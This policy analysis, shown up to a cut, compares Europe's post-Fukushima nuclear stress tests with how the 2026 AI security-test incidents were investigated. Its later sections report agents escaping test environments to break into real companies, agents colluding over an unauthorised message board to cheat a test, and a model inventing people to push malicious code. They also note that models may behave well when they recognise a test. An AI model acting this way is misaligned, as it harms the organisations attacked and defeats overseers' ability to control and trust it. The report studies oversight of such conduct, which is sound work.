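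Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant later experienced two of the losses that operators were asked to assume in the stress tests. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022, and fighting repeatedly cut its off-site power. Emergency diesel generators powered the essential cooling systems until workers restored a power line. In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's cooling water.

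After the dam's destruction, the IAEA, which had stationed experts at the plant since September 2022, said the plant's separate cooling pond held enough water for some months. Staff later drilled wells for a more lasting supply. All six reactors had already stopped generating electricity, so their fuel produced much less heat than it would have just after running at full power. The plant's survival therefore doesn't show how long an operating reactor could cope with the same losses.

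It is also limited evidence for the equipment that operators bought after Fukushima, because the main emergency diesel generators were part of the original design. The additional mobile generators and pumps would have mattered most if the diesel generators had failed too.

The analysis behind the stress tests was more relevant, because the reviewers had strongly recommended alternative means of cooling. The Commission's technical paper, extracts of which were published by NS Energy, listed wells with independently powered pumps among its examples. But at Zaporizhzhia, workers drilled the new wells only after the reservoir had drained.

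The tests had considered much shorter emergencies. The Commission reported that plants had enough water on site to cool essential systems for at least six to eight days, but Zaporizhzhia lost its reservoir indefinitely. It also had to operate under military occupation with fewer staff, while deliveries and repairs depended on the fighting. The tests considered that damaged roads might isolate a plant, but not that an army might control the site and keep out the national regulator.

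Ukraine's final stress test report is dated December 2023, when the Zaporizhzhia plant had been under occupation for 21 months. Ukraine's regulator could not properly confirm that improvements there were in place and working, because its inspectors could not enter the plant.

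## How the method was used again in Europe and beyond

ENSREG's Board called the stress tests an exceptional exercise that Europe could not repeat often, and nobody has repeated them there in full. EU law now requires a narrower review, covering one safety subject, at least every six years. These reviews have taken much longer than the stress tests did, and foreign experts have visited fewer plants. Several countries outside the EU adopted the original method, with mixed results.

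### What governments accepted in 2014

The European Commission presented a draft law in June 2013. Energy commissioner Günther Oettinger said that it "aims to 'Europeanise' nuclear safety" and hoped that member states would not reject it (Rosemberg, 2013, *EU wants six-yearly post-Fukushima nuclear stress tests*). The formal text, *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 2009/71/EURATOM* (European Commission, 2013), followed in October. The Commission argued that parts of the industry had not voluntarily learned from earlier accidents and that regulators had not made them do so, even in Japan, despite its reputation for safety.

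Governments adopted a weaker version on 8 July 2014. The table compares the proposal with the final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014).

| Subject | Proposal of October 2013 | Directive of July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of review topic | The Commission chooses if governments cannot agree | Governments choose |
| The Commission's part in reviews | Participant | Observer |
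| Slow follow-up | Regulators from other countries carry out a verification mission | Countries take "appropriate follow-up measures" |
| Review after an accident | Within six months, of the plant concerned | "Without undue delay", subject not specified |
| Regulator's part in making rules | Defines them | Proposes them, defines them or takes part in defining them |
| Regulator's enforcement powers | Carries out enforcement, including suspending operation | Proposes or carries out enforcement |
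| Appointment and dismissal of regulator's staff | Countries must set criteria | No such duty |
| Penalties for breaking national safety rules | Must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" | No such clause |

The verification missions were probably the most important loss. Foreign regulators would have checked on overdue work, although they could not have ordered anyone to complete it. After the stress tests, some countries stopped publishing updates on their improvements, and nobody could send a team to find out why.

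The proposal also required governments to write common safety guidelines based on each review's results. Dehousse and Verhoeven list a mechanism for such guidelines among the directive's achievements, but the clause they cite only requires regulators to exchange information with colleagues in neighbouring countries.

The directive's preamble says that a summary report on a topical review "should not aim to rank the safety of nuclear installations". It adds that the Commission should, whenever practicable, tell member states before using the results in its policy documents. Both provisions look like a response to the Commission's decision in October 2012 to publish its reactor-by-reactor table over the regulators' objections.

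### Stronger rules on independence

The 2014 directive is more specific than its predecessor about what makes a regulator independent. A regulator may not seek or take instructions from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must have its own budget allocation, enough qualified staff, and procedures for handling conflicts of interest. It must also be able to publish safety information without clearance from another body.

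These rules would have made it harder to defend an arrangement like Japan's before Fukushima, where the regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. They would have changed less in Belgium, where only the government could issue most binding rules for nuclear plants. The directive still allows this, because a regulator need only "participate in the definition" of requirements. The Commission's wording would probably have required Belgium to give its regulator more power.

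Governments had until 15 August 2017 to write the directive into national law. The Commission took formal steps against several that had left gaps, and Euratom later reported that seven infringement procedures had been closed. The directive also kept the requirement, in place since 2009, for an international review of regulators every ten years.

### The duty to invite reviewers after an accident

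Article 8e requires the country concerned to ensure that "an international peer review is invited without undue delay" if an accident leads to a situation that would require emergency measures outside the plant or other measures to protect the public.

This takes one decision away from a government when it may be reluctant to let outsiders in. The six-month deadline in the proposal was demanding but not unrealistic, since an IAEA team was already in Japan in May 2011, about two months after the Fukushima accident.

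The clause does not specify who chooses the reviewers, or whether they should examine the plant, the regulator or the emergency response. The directive requires countries to publish reports on topical reviews, but not on reviews after an accident. It also defines an accident as an "unintended event", so a government might argue that the clause does not apply after sabotage.

The clause would not have produced the stress tests, because Fukushima was outside the EU and no member state would have had to invite reviewers. If a serious accident happened in France, France would have to invite reviewers, but the clause would not require other countries to re-examine their own plants. A Europe-wide exercise would again depend on a political decision like the one EU leaders took in March 2011.

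### The first topical review: ageing

ENSREG devoted the first topical peer review to how operators manage the ageing of reactors, a subject that critics had faulted the stress tests for ignoring. The review covered 153 power reactors and 16 research reactors, according to *Erstes themenbezogenes Peer Review (TPR)*, a fact sheet from the German environment ministry (BMUV). The reviewers looked at the operators' overall programmes and at four kinds of component: reactor pressure vessels, electrical cables, concealed pipework and concrete containments.

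The method followed the three stages of the stress tests. According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, 19 countries took part, and reviewers and members of the public submitted more than 2,300 questions. About 140 experts then met for a week in May 2018. The review did not include a round of country visits, and the European Commission (2018) listed visits and more experts among the possible changes for the next review.

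The Council of the European Union (2019) noted the main conclusion, that every country with nuclear power plants had programmes for managing ageing. This is a modest finding, because a programme can exist without working well. The findings on individual countries were more useful. ENSREG judged them against an "expected level of performance", whereas the stress tests had no agreed level for safety margins. Countries promised, among other things, to inspect concealed pipes better and to make sure cables would work in extreme accident conditions. Their action plans were due in September 2019.

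### The second topical review: fire

ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025) describes a review of fire protection in 22 countries: 18 EU member states, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A fire can disable several safety systems at once, as the flood did at Fukushima Daiichi, but none of the earlier European reviews after the accident had covered fire protection.

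The second review covered fuel factories, waste stores and plants being dismantled as well as reactors. To keep the work manageable, national regulators selected 122 installations to represent the rest. The leaders of the review teams examined these choices and recommended adding some installations or justifying the selection better, but each regulator made the final decision. A regulator could therefore have left out a plant it expected to do badly, though there is no evidence that any regulator did so.

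Joint Project, a network of groups concerned about nuclear risk, asked for the specification to ensure that regulators selected older installations, because newer ones tend to have better built-in fire protection (Joint Project, *TPR TS comments resolution*, 2023). The network also commissioned Oda Becker, co-author of Greenpeace's 2012 study of the stress tests, to ask questions about the national reports and analyse the answers (Joint Project, 2025).

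The reviewers found no critical deficiencies. They recorded 39 areas of good performance and 56 areas for improvement (ENSREG's website gives 38 and 54). They also identified three problems that needed work at European level. Information about fires was scattered across several databases, some kinds of installation lacked detailed guidance for safety analysis, and new ignition sources such as lithium-ion batteries needed attention.

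Fire's share of the calculated risk of core damage differed widely between countries, even for plants with similar reactors. The national reports did not contain enough information for the reviewers to establish why. The cause could be a real difference in fire protection, which would matter a great deal, or only a difference in calculation methods. A review intended to compare countries should have been able to tell which.

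The reviewers also noted that analysts generally assumed a single fire, although an earthquake could start several in different parts of a plant. Combinations of hazards had been a weak point in the stress tests too. But many countries had designed the fire protection around important safety equipment to survive an earthquake, and several had checked or upgraded it after Fukushima.

Countries were still preparing their responses when ENSREG published the summary report in May 2025. In *EU-level reports TPR II*, ENSREG promised to provide the national action plans, and one of its own, "when available in 2025-26".

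### Depth, candour and speed

The table compares the two topical reviews with the stress tests. The start dates for the topical reviews mark the beginning of preparation. Their question totals include questions from the public, while the 2012 total for the stress tests covers only questions from reviewers.

| | Stress tests | Ageing | Fire protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to final report | March 2011 to April 2012 | June 2015 to October 2018 | November 2020 to May 2025 |
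| From national reports to final report | 4 months | About 10 months | 18 months |
| Countries | 17 | 19 | 22 |
| Reviewers | Over 70 | Over 50 | 48, with rapporteurs |
| Written questions | 2,014 | Over 2,300 | Over 2,600 |
| Main meetings | Two weeks | One week | Two meetings of four days |
| Visits | All 17 countries, then eight more sites | No country visits | Selected research reactors |

The clearest change is that the later reviews took longer. The ageing review lasted more than three years, according to the Council of the European Union, and the fire review took four and a half. Without an emergency there was less reason to hurry, and the extra time should have improved the analysis. Regulators had about 17 months between the final specification on fire and the date when most national reports were published, so they could not blame missing information on a short deadline, as they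 had done in 2012.

The topical reviews examined one subject in more depth than the stress tests could, but reviewers had fewer chances to check what they read. During the fire review, they visited only research reactors. ENSREG explained that other international missions examine fire protection less thoroughly there than at power plants. This was a sensible use of a few visits, but for power plants the reviewers therefore relied entirely on documents and discussion.

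The best evidence on the countries' candour is that they had already identified 43 of the 56 areas for improvement in their own reports. The foreign reviewers added the other 13 across 22 countries, or fewer than one each on average. In the UK, they endorsed three weaknesses that the country had reported itself, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire safety at UK nuclear sites praised in European peer review*. Regulators may have become more open, perhaps because they expected colleagues to question them, or reviewers may have mostly accepted the lists they were given. The totals fit both explanations, and only a much closer inspection of some plants could show how many weaknesses everyone had missed.

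The wording was also cautious. Joint Project had asked ENSREG to explain that "areas for improvement" meant deficits. ENSREG replied that the specification now used "weaknesses" instead, but the final report still classified its findings as areas for improvement. In France, ASNR introduced the results in *Protection of French nuclear installations against the risk of fire* by saying that the review had identified many areas of good performance.

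Few members of the public followed the reviews closely enough to object. More than 140 people joined an online event about the fire review in 2021, most likely including many from the industry and regulators, but ENSREG saw less interest later. In 2012 the press had studied leaked drafts closely. Without that attention, regulators can work more calmly, but they are under less pressure to explain an awkward finding.

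The third review will run from 2027 to 2031. WENRA (2026) is considering three topics: operating experience, grid instability, and climate change and natural hazards. A review of climate change and natural hazards would revisit the weakest part of the 2012 national reports and show whether countries now calculate the margins that many left out.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, examined the Commission's role in nuclear safety in 2020. It found that the Commission was fulfilling its duties but recommended updating its legal framework and its procedures for checking whether countries had put Euratom directives into national law, according to Agence Europe's *Commission contributes to nuclear safety in EU*. The audit did not cover technical safety or how member states applied the international safety framework (European Court of Auditors, 2020).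 The audit is useful evidence about the Commission's supervision, but it cannot show whether the topical reviews made any national regulator stricter.

### Belarus and other countries outside the EU

By 2013, Belarus, Armenia and Turkey had agreed to use the stress test method on their own timetables, according to the European Commission. Belarus was the hardest case because Lithuania, a neighbouring EU country, opposed the Belarusian plant altogether. A Russian state company was building the plant's two reactors at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Lithuania declared the plant a threat to its national security.

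Belarus completed its national report in 2017, before either of its two reactors was running. ENSREG sent a team in March 2018 and published broadly favourable findings that July, though it made recommendations on earthquakes and other subjects. The review was well timed, since changes are usually easier to make before a reactor starts. Belarus published an action plan in 2019, and ENSREG wanted to review that too.

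Belarus connected the plant's first reactor to the grid in November 2020, before ENSREG's team visited in February 2021 to check the action plan. The team first looked at the recommendations it considered most urgent and reported progress on them in March. Belarus began commercial operation in June. The European Parliament had called for it to wait until it had carried out all the recommendations.

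Belarus took part in the review. It provided a report, admitted the visitors and made some changes, but it controlled the timetable and started the reactor when it chose. A peer review could give Lithuania information about the plant that would otherwise have been hard to get, but neither Lithuania nor the EU gained a say in when the reactor started. Their main leverage was economic. Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the plant came online, but Belarus went on to finish the second reactor.

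The stress tests also did not address Lithuania's main objection, the choice of site, because they took each plant's location as given. In 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental effects across borders, found that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site. A favourable stress test did not contradict that finding and was unlikely to reassure Lithuania, which did not want the plant there.

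Armenia's only nuclear plant, at Metsamor, is an old Soviet design in an earthquake zone. European experts reviewed its stress test in 2016. The work was still under way ten years later, and ENSREG's *Documents* include a peer review of Armenia's 2025 action plan. The EU also paid for safety work there. The European Court of Auditors (2026) examined the results of such spending in Armenia and five other countries and concluded that the Commission lacked a comprehensive strategy and robust monitoring for its nuclear safety work abroad.

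Taiwan invited European reviewers in 2013. It is not a member of the IAEA, so it had fewer ways to get an international opinion. Turkey agreed to use the method before it had an operating nuclear power plant, and it later volunteered for the EU's fire review. Both took part voluntarily, so neither case showed what reviewers could do if a government proceeded without them.

### Infrastructure tests after the Nord Stream sabotage

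On 26 September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. Within ten days, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had proposed stress tests of Europe's critical infrastructure. As in March 2011, politicians responded to a sudden event by announcing tests before anyone had settled how to carry them out. Galbusera and colleagues had studied the nuclear stress tests in 2014 as a possible model for other infrastructure.

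In December 2022, EU governments agreed on a non-binding recommendation that national authorities test the operators of critical infrastructure against deliberate threats such as sabotage, following principles agreed at European level. The authorities were to begin with energy and complete those tests by the end of 2023. The Commission supported the work and gathered information about the results.

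These tests kept the assessments by operators and national authorities but had no peer review like the one in 2012, and the public had no set of national reports to compare. Secrecy was easier to justify than it had been for floods and earthquakes, because a list of weak points in a gas network would help an attacker. In 2011, the EU had made the same choice about attacks on nuclear plants.

A directive adopted in the same month went somewhat further for companies that provide essential services to six or more member states. It allows the Commission to organise advisory missions to these companies, with experts from the countries that depend on the service. The missions can examine sensitive details without publishing them, but they review how a company protects itself, not how strictly a national authority supervises it.

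## How the AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

Between July and September 2026, the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. A British government institute reported a similar case. These incidents did far less damage than the Fukushima accident, but they give a good idea of what review currently follows when an AI model does something its developer did not intend. The developers mostly investigated themselves, though two let outside researchers in. The European Commission, which has the strongest legal powers, was still reading two companies' answers in December.

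### What happened

In these tests, a model typically has to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from misusing a model, because they want to measure the most it can do. This is safe only if the model cannot harm real systems.

The first case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. An *agent* is a model that works through a long task largely by itself. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had found their own way out of a closed test environment, whereas at Anthropic and Meta, configuration errors had left internet access open, according to Reuters'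 *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

| Who ran or commissioned the test | When it happened | What the models did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported an attack, then OpenAI accepted responsibility |
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | Broke into several organisations in four incidents | Anthropic's reports of July and September |
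| Meta | Date not given | Broke into one unnamed organisation | Meta's confirmation on 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Broke into three companies | A newspaper report in September, which Google confirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Tried to deceive real people and plant malicious code | The institute's own report |

Irregular, a security contractor that builds and runs such tests, was involved in incidents at all four companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would fix its procedures as if the responsibility were its own.

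### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, its staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims the company had reached had not noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them without the search.

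In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure. Its Claude models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, and had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On this account, there was less reason to doubt the models' *alignment*, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend.

In September, Anthropic revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Researchers had restarted the models at various points in the original record and changed the evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a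 task. It also admitted that it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

The second report was less flattering to Anthropic than the first, which suggests the company was candid. But the change also means that a company's account written within a week of discovery is weak evidence about the cause. A government that had acted on the July report might have tightened the rules for test environments and paid too little attention to the models.

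The first count was also too low. In August, while assembling records for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which staff had therefore found by preparing for the review, before it began. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

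In October, Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had tried to break into government websites during tests (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

Anthropic published the full record of only the worst incident, which involved Mythos 5. It had said in July that it could not yet release the other records because it had to protect the victims. Outsiders can therefore check its interpretation of that incident, but for the others they depend on Anthropic's summaries or on METR.

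### Outside reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI let in outside researchers within weeks. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board, and that agents had worked together for days on ways to cheat in a test (Greenblatt, 2026).

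OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day as the outside reports. However, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR and Redwood had access to information that no outsider could have got from published documents, but OpenAI set some of the limits on their review. It defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the reviewers mostly kept to that period. It could also remove material from their report. METR sensibly stated that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the nuclear stress tests, by contrast, the foreign review team made the final decisions on the text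 of each country report.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous on paper. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it considers necessary.

METR wants outside reviews to become routine. According to The Decoder, it has proposed that companies log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. METR has no authority to require this, and a company that expects an unfavourable report can decline to invite METR in.

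### Meta and Google

Much less is known about the other two companies' investigations. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta told Fortune it was investigating and would publish "a full retrospective". Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal had described it, about four months after the break-ins. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) stated that the model, Gemini, reportedly took no information from the systems it entered. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticized Google for keeping quiet for so long.

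On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta a long list of questions (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a time-stamped account of the incident, the complete records of the test runs, and an explanation of why nobody had stopped the model. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency about the incident, which suggests that a member of Congress had no other way to find out. She requested a reply within a month, but a single senator cannot compel a company to answer.

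The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, also recorded Meta's case in its public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary and a warning that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Such a register helps people keep track of incidents, but nobody at the OECD had examined the model or questioned Meta's staff.

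### The case at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where agents were attempting a hacking exercise. They shut down the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

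In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been close and that avoiding it had depended on alert people.

AISI had deliberately given these agents access to the internet, so they had not escaped from anything, and the institute was investigating its own decisions as well as the models. It acknowledged fairly frankly that it had judged this access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider, that it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and that in some runs a faulty instruction had made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules.

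AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted other affected parties. It also planned an independent review by METR, so in this case a government body was asking a private organisation to check its work.

The October follow-up came closest to two bodies checking each other. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

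Anthropic had analysed the same incident independently, as AISI (2026) acknowledged. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models may be better trained, or they may more often recognise a test and behave well because of it, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real use. This important disagreement would have been much harder to notice if only the developer had studied the case.

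### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has far more legal power over AI models than it had over nuclear plants in 2011. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office directly supervises *general-purpose models*, which can perform many kinds of task. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission can require a company to restrict a model or take it off the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, three days after Anthropic's first report. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

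The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those that present a "systemic risk", to test the models, document the results, and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, with deadlines that depend on severity (Tech Policy Press). OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required this report but may not cover future incidents.

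A main source of doubt is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that nobody knows how this applies to a model that leaves a closed test and attacks real systems. A company could argue that it never meant to test anything in the real world, and the Commission could reply that the attack still happened there. The question is particularly awkward for OpenAI because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release.

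The Commission said the Act gave it the tools it needed. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Rejecting an inadequate answer is some evidence of rigor, as it was when the Dutch nuclear regulator asked the operator of Borssele for more in 2011.

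Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which may be a way around the exemption. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not announced any findings. The national regulators in the stress tests finished their reports within seven months of starting. However, they already employed inspectors who knew the plants, while the AI Office was using its powers for the first time.

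### What the UK and the United States can demand

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.1 itself in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. The model took severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models under voluntary agreements.

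*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had incident reporting rules for general-purpose AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline.

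In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company normally does not. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI had no legal duty in the United States to report what its agents had done. At a later policy event, Arnold called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate (LawAI).

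### No common examination

As of early December 2026, no incident is known to have led several governments to examine all the major developers against one specification. The Commission acts for 27 countries and can compel answers, but its known requests went to only two companies. Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins before the requests became public. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, but it is not a public authority. AISI compared models from several developers, but it is one country's research institute and looked at only one pattern of behaviour.

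Governments already have a body in which they could agree on a common test. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. By mid-2025, its members had run three joint tests, giving the same models the same tasks in several countries. The later tests covered different languages and the behaviour of AI agents. The institutes wanted to learn why their results differed and how to improve their methods, not to judge developers' safety practices, and no company had to respond to the findings.

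Irregular was involved in incidents at four developers, so it would have been an obvious subject for a shared inquiry. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, which also began its own investigation, while Meta looked into its case separately. No government is known to have examined Irregular's test environments across all four companies.

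## Whether governments could run such a review after a major AI incident

To review AI developers as Europe reviewed its nuclear plants, governments would need a common set of questions, companies that are required to answer them, national authorities able to check the answers, and foreign experts to check the authorities' work. Governments could write the questions quickly and probably find the experts. The national check is most likely to fail, because the American and British bodies that test AI models cannot compel a developer to answer. The other serious problem is that AI models change far more in a year than reactors do.

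### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many researchers distrust any comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and collected the common criticisms of doing so. AI is software, which is much harder to monitor than uranium. It has uses throughout the economy, private companies dominate its development, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. The IAEA, which many writers propose as a model, has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

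Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that the IAEA's verification methods would fail for technical reasons. It suggests something like the US Food and Drug Administration instead, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

Several of these objections apply mainly to the control of nuclear weapons, where inspectors look for material that a state may be hiding. In a stress test, an authority questions a known company about systems it admits to having. Private ownership is not a great obstacle either, since TEPCO was a private company. Governments also do not have to agree about the danger. Austria and France took part in the same review even though they disagreed in 2011 about whether to use nuclear power at all.

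The objections about speed and general use are harder to answer. A nuclear plant occupies one enclosed site, whereas a model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. A review would have to concentrate on what the developer controls, so it would miss some of the ways customers could cause harm.

Hatz defends the comparison because, even where the two technologies differ, it can supply useful concepts, show what would not work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The works closest to the stress tests, those on domestic safety regulation, were fairly optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation. The think tank CIRSD published a reply to the critics, which argues that the United States should learn from its nuclear past to lead on AI policy without monopolising it.

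*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. It also cites, as a warning, Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japan's system before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Serious problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. An AI stress test could fail in the same way if companies filled in a questionnaire and nobody followed up on the awkward answers.

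### What Europe had in 2011

Countries joined the stress tests voluntarily, but their regulators had power over every plant, so operators had to take part. ASN, the French regulator, wrote the definition of the tests into a formal resolution on 5 May, a week before ENSREG reached agreement (ASN, 2011). FANC, the Belgian regulator, says it had to send its requirements to the operator by 4 July.

The EU's AI Office has comparable powers over models on the European market, though it is unclear how far they cover models still in testing. Elsewhere, cooperation is mostly voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that by early 2026 Britain had not passed a law requiring evaluations, and that the mandate of its AI Security Institute had changed twice in 15 months.

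*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful about voluntary testing. It cites the joint British and American tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI as proof that public bodies can audit developers. The tests show that the institutes that ran them have the skill to do so, but not what would happen if a company expected a damaging result.

A legislature could partly make up for the missing powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Japan's parliamentary commission obtained the most damaging evidence about its nuclear regulator this way. But a majority of legislators would have to support a subpoena, and they would need technical staff to understand what they received.

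*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes permanently giving a government agency the power to obtain everything it needs to find the root cause of an incident, and to require companies to make the changes it recommends. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has similar powers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, so it had people on site who knew the equipment. Lacking such powers would damage an AI review more than any other missing condition, since the companies with the worst answers would have the most reason to refuse to answer.

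WENRA could draft the nuclear specification within a month because its members already knew one another and had written standards together. The AI institutes also have an international network and have run joint tests. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing, and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The AI Office, the British institute and a few others could still draft the questions, but they would find it much harder to get answers from American companies without the American government.

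Europe's nuclear regulators partly shared standards, through IAEA guidance and WENRA's reference levels, while each AI developer largely writes its own safety framework. Some of the authors Hatz reviewed want governments or companies to settle risk categories and acceptable thresholds in advance. The nuclear experience suggests a review could start without such agreement, at least for questions about how long something takes or lasts, though reviewers would have no agreed basis for calling a time too long.

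Countries without plants under review had no reactors of their own to defend, and they asked about a sixth of the written questions in the 2012 peer review. Most countries have no leading AI developer, so disinterested governments would be easy to find. Experienced experts would be harder to find, because few people have examined a leading developer's systems from the inside, and many of those have worked for one. Researchers at METR and Redwood have done it as outsiders, but at the companies' invitation. Governments could appoint such people and give them a mandate that does not depend on a company's goodwill.

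EU leaders ordered the stress tests two weeks after the earthquake, and ENSREG was due to meet the following Monday, as Spillmann reported. EU leaders could order a similar review of AI companies that sell in Europe, but no comparable body could order both the United States and China to conduct one.

A bad enough accident might make governments more willing to cooperate. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led politicians to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The proposals failed, largely because of the Cold War. A government that wanted to use such a brief opportunity for AI would benefit from having the review questions ready beforehand.

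### Few developers and few national authorities

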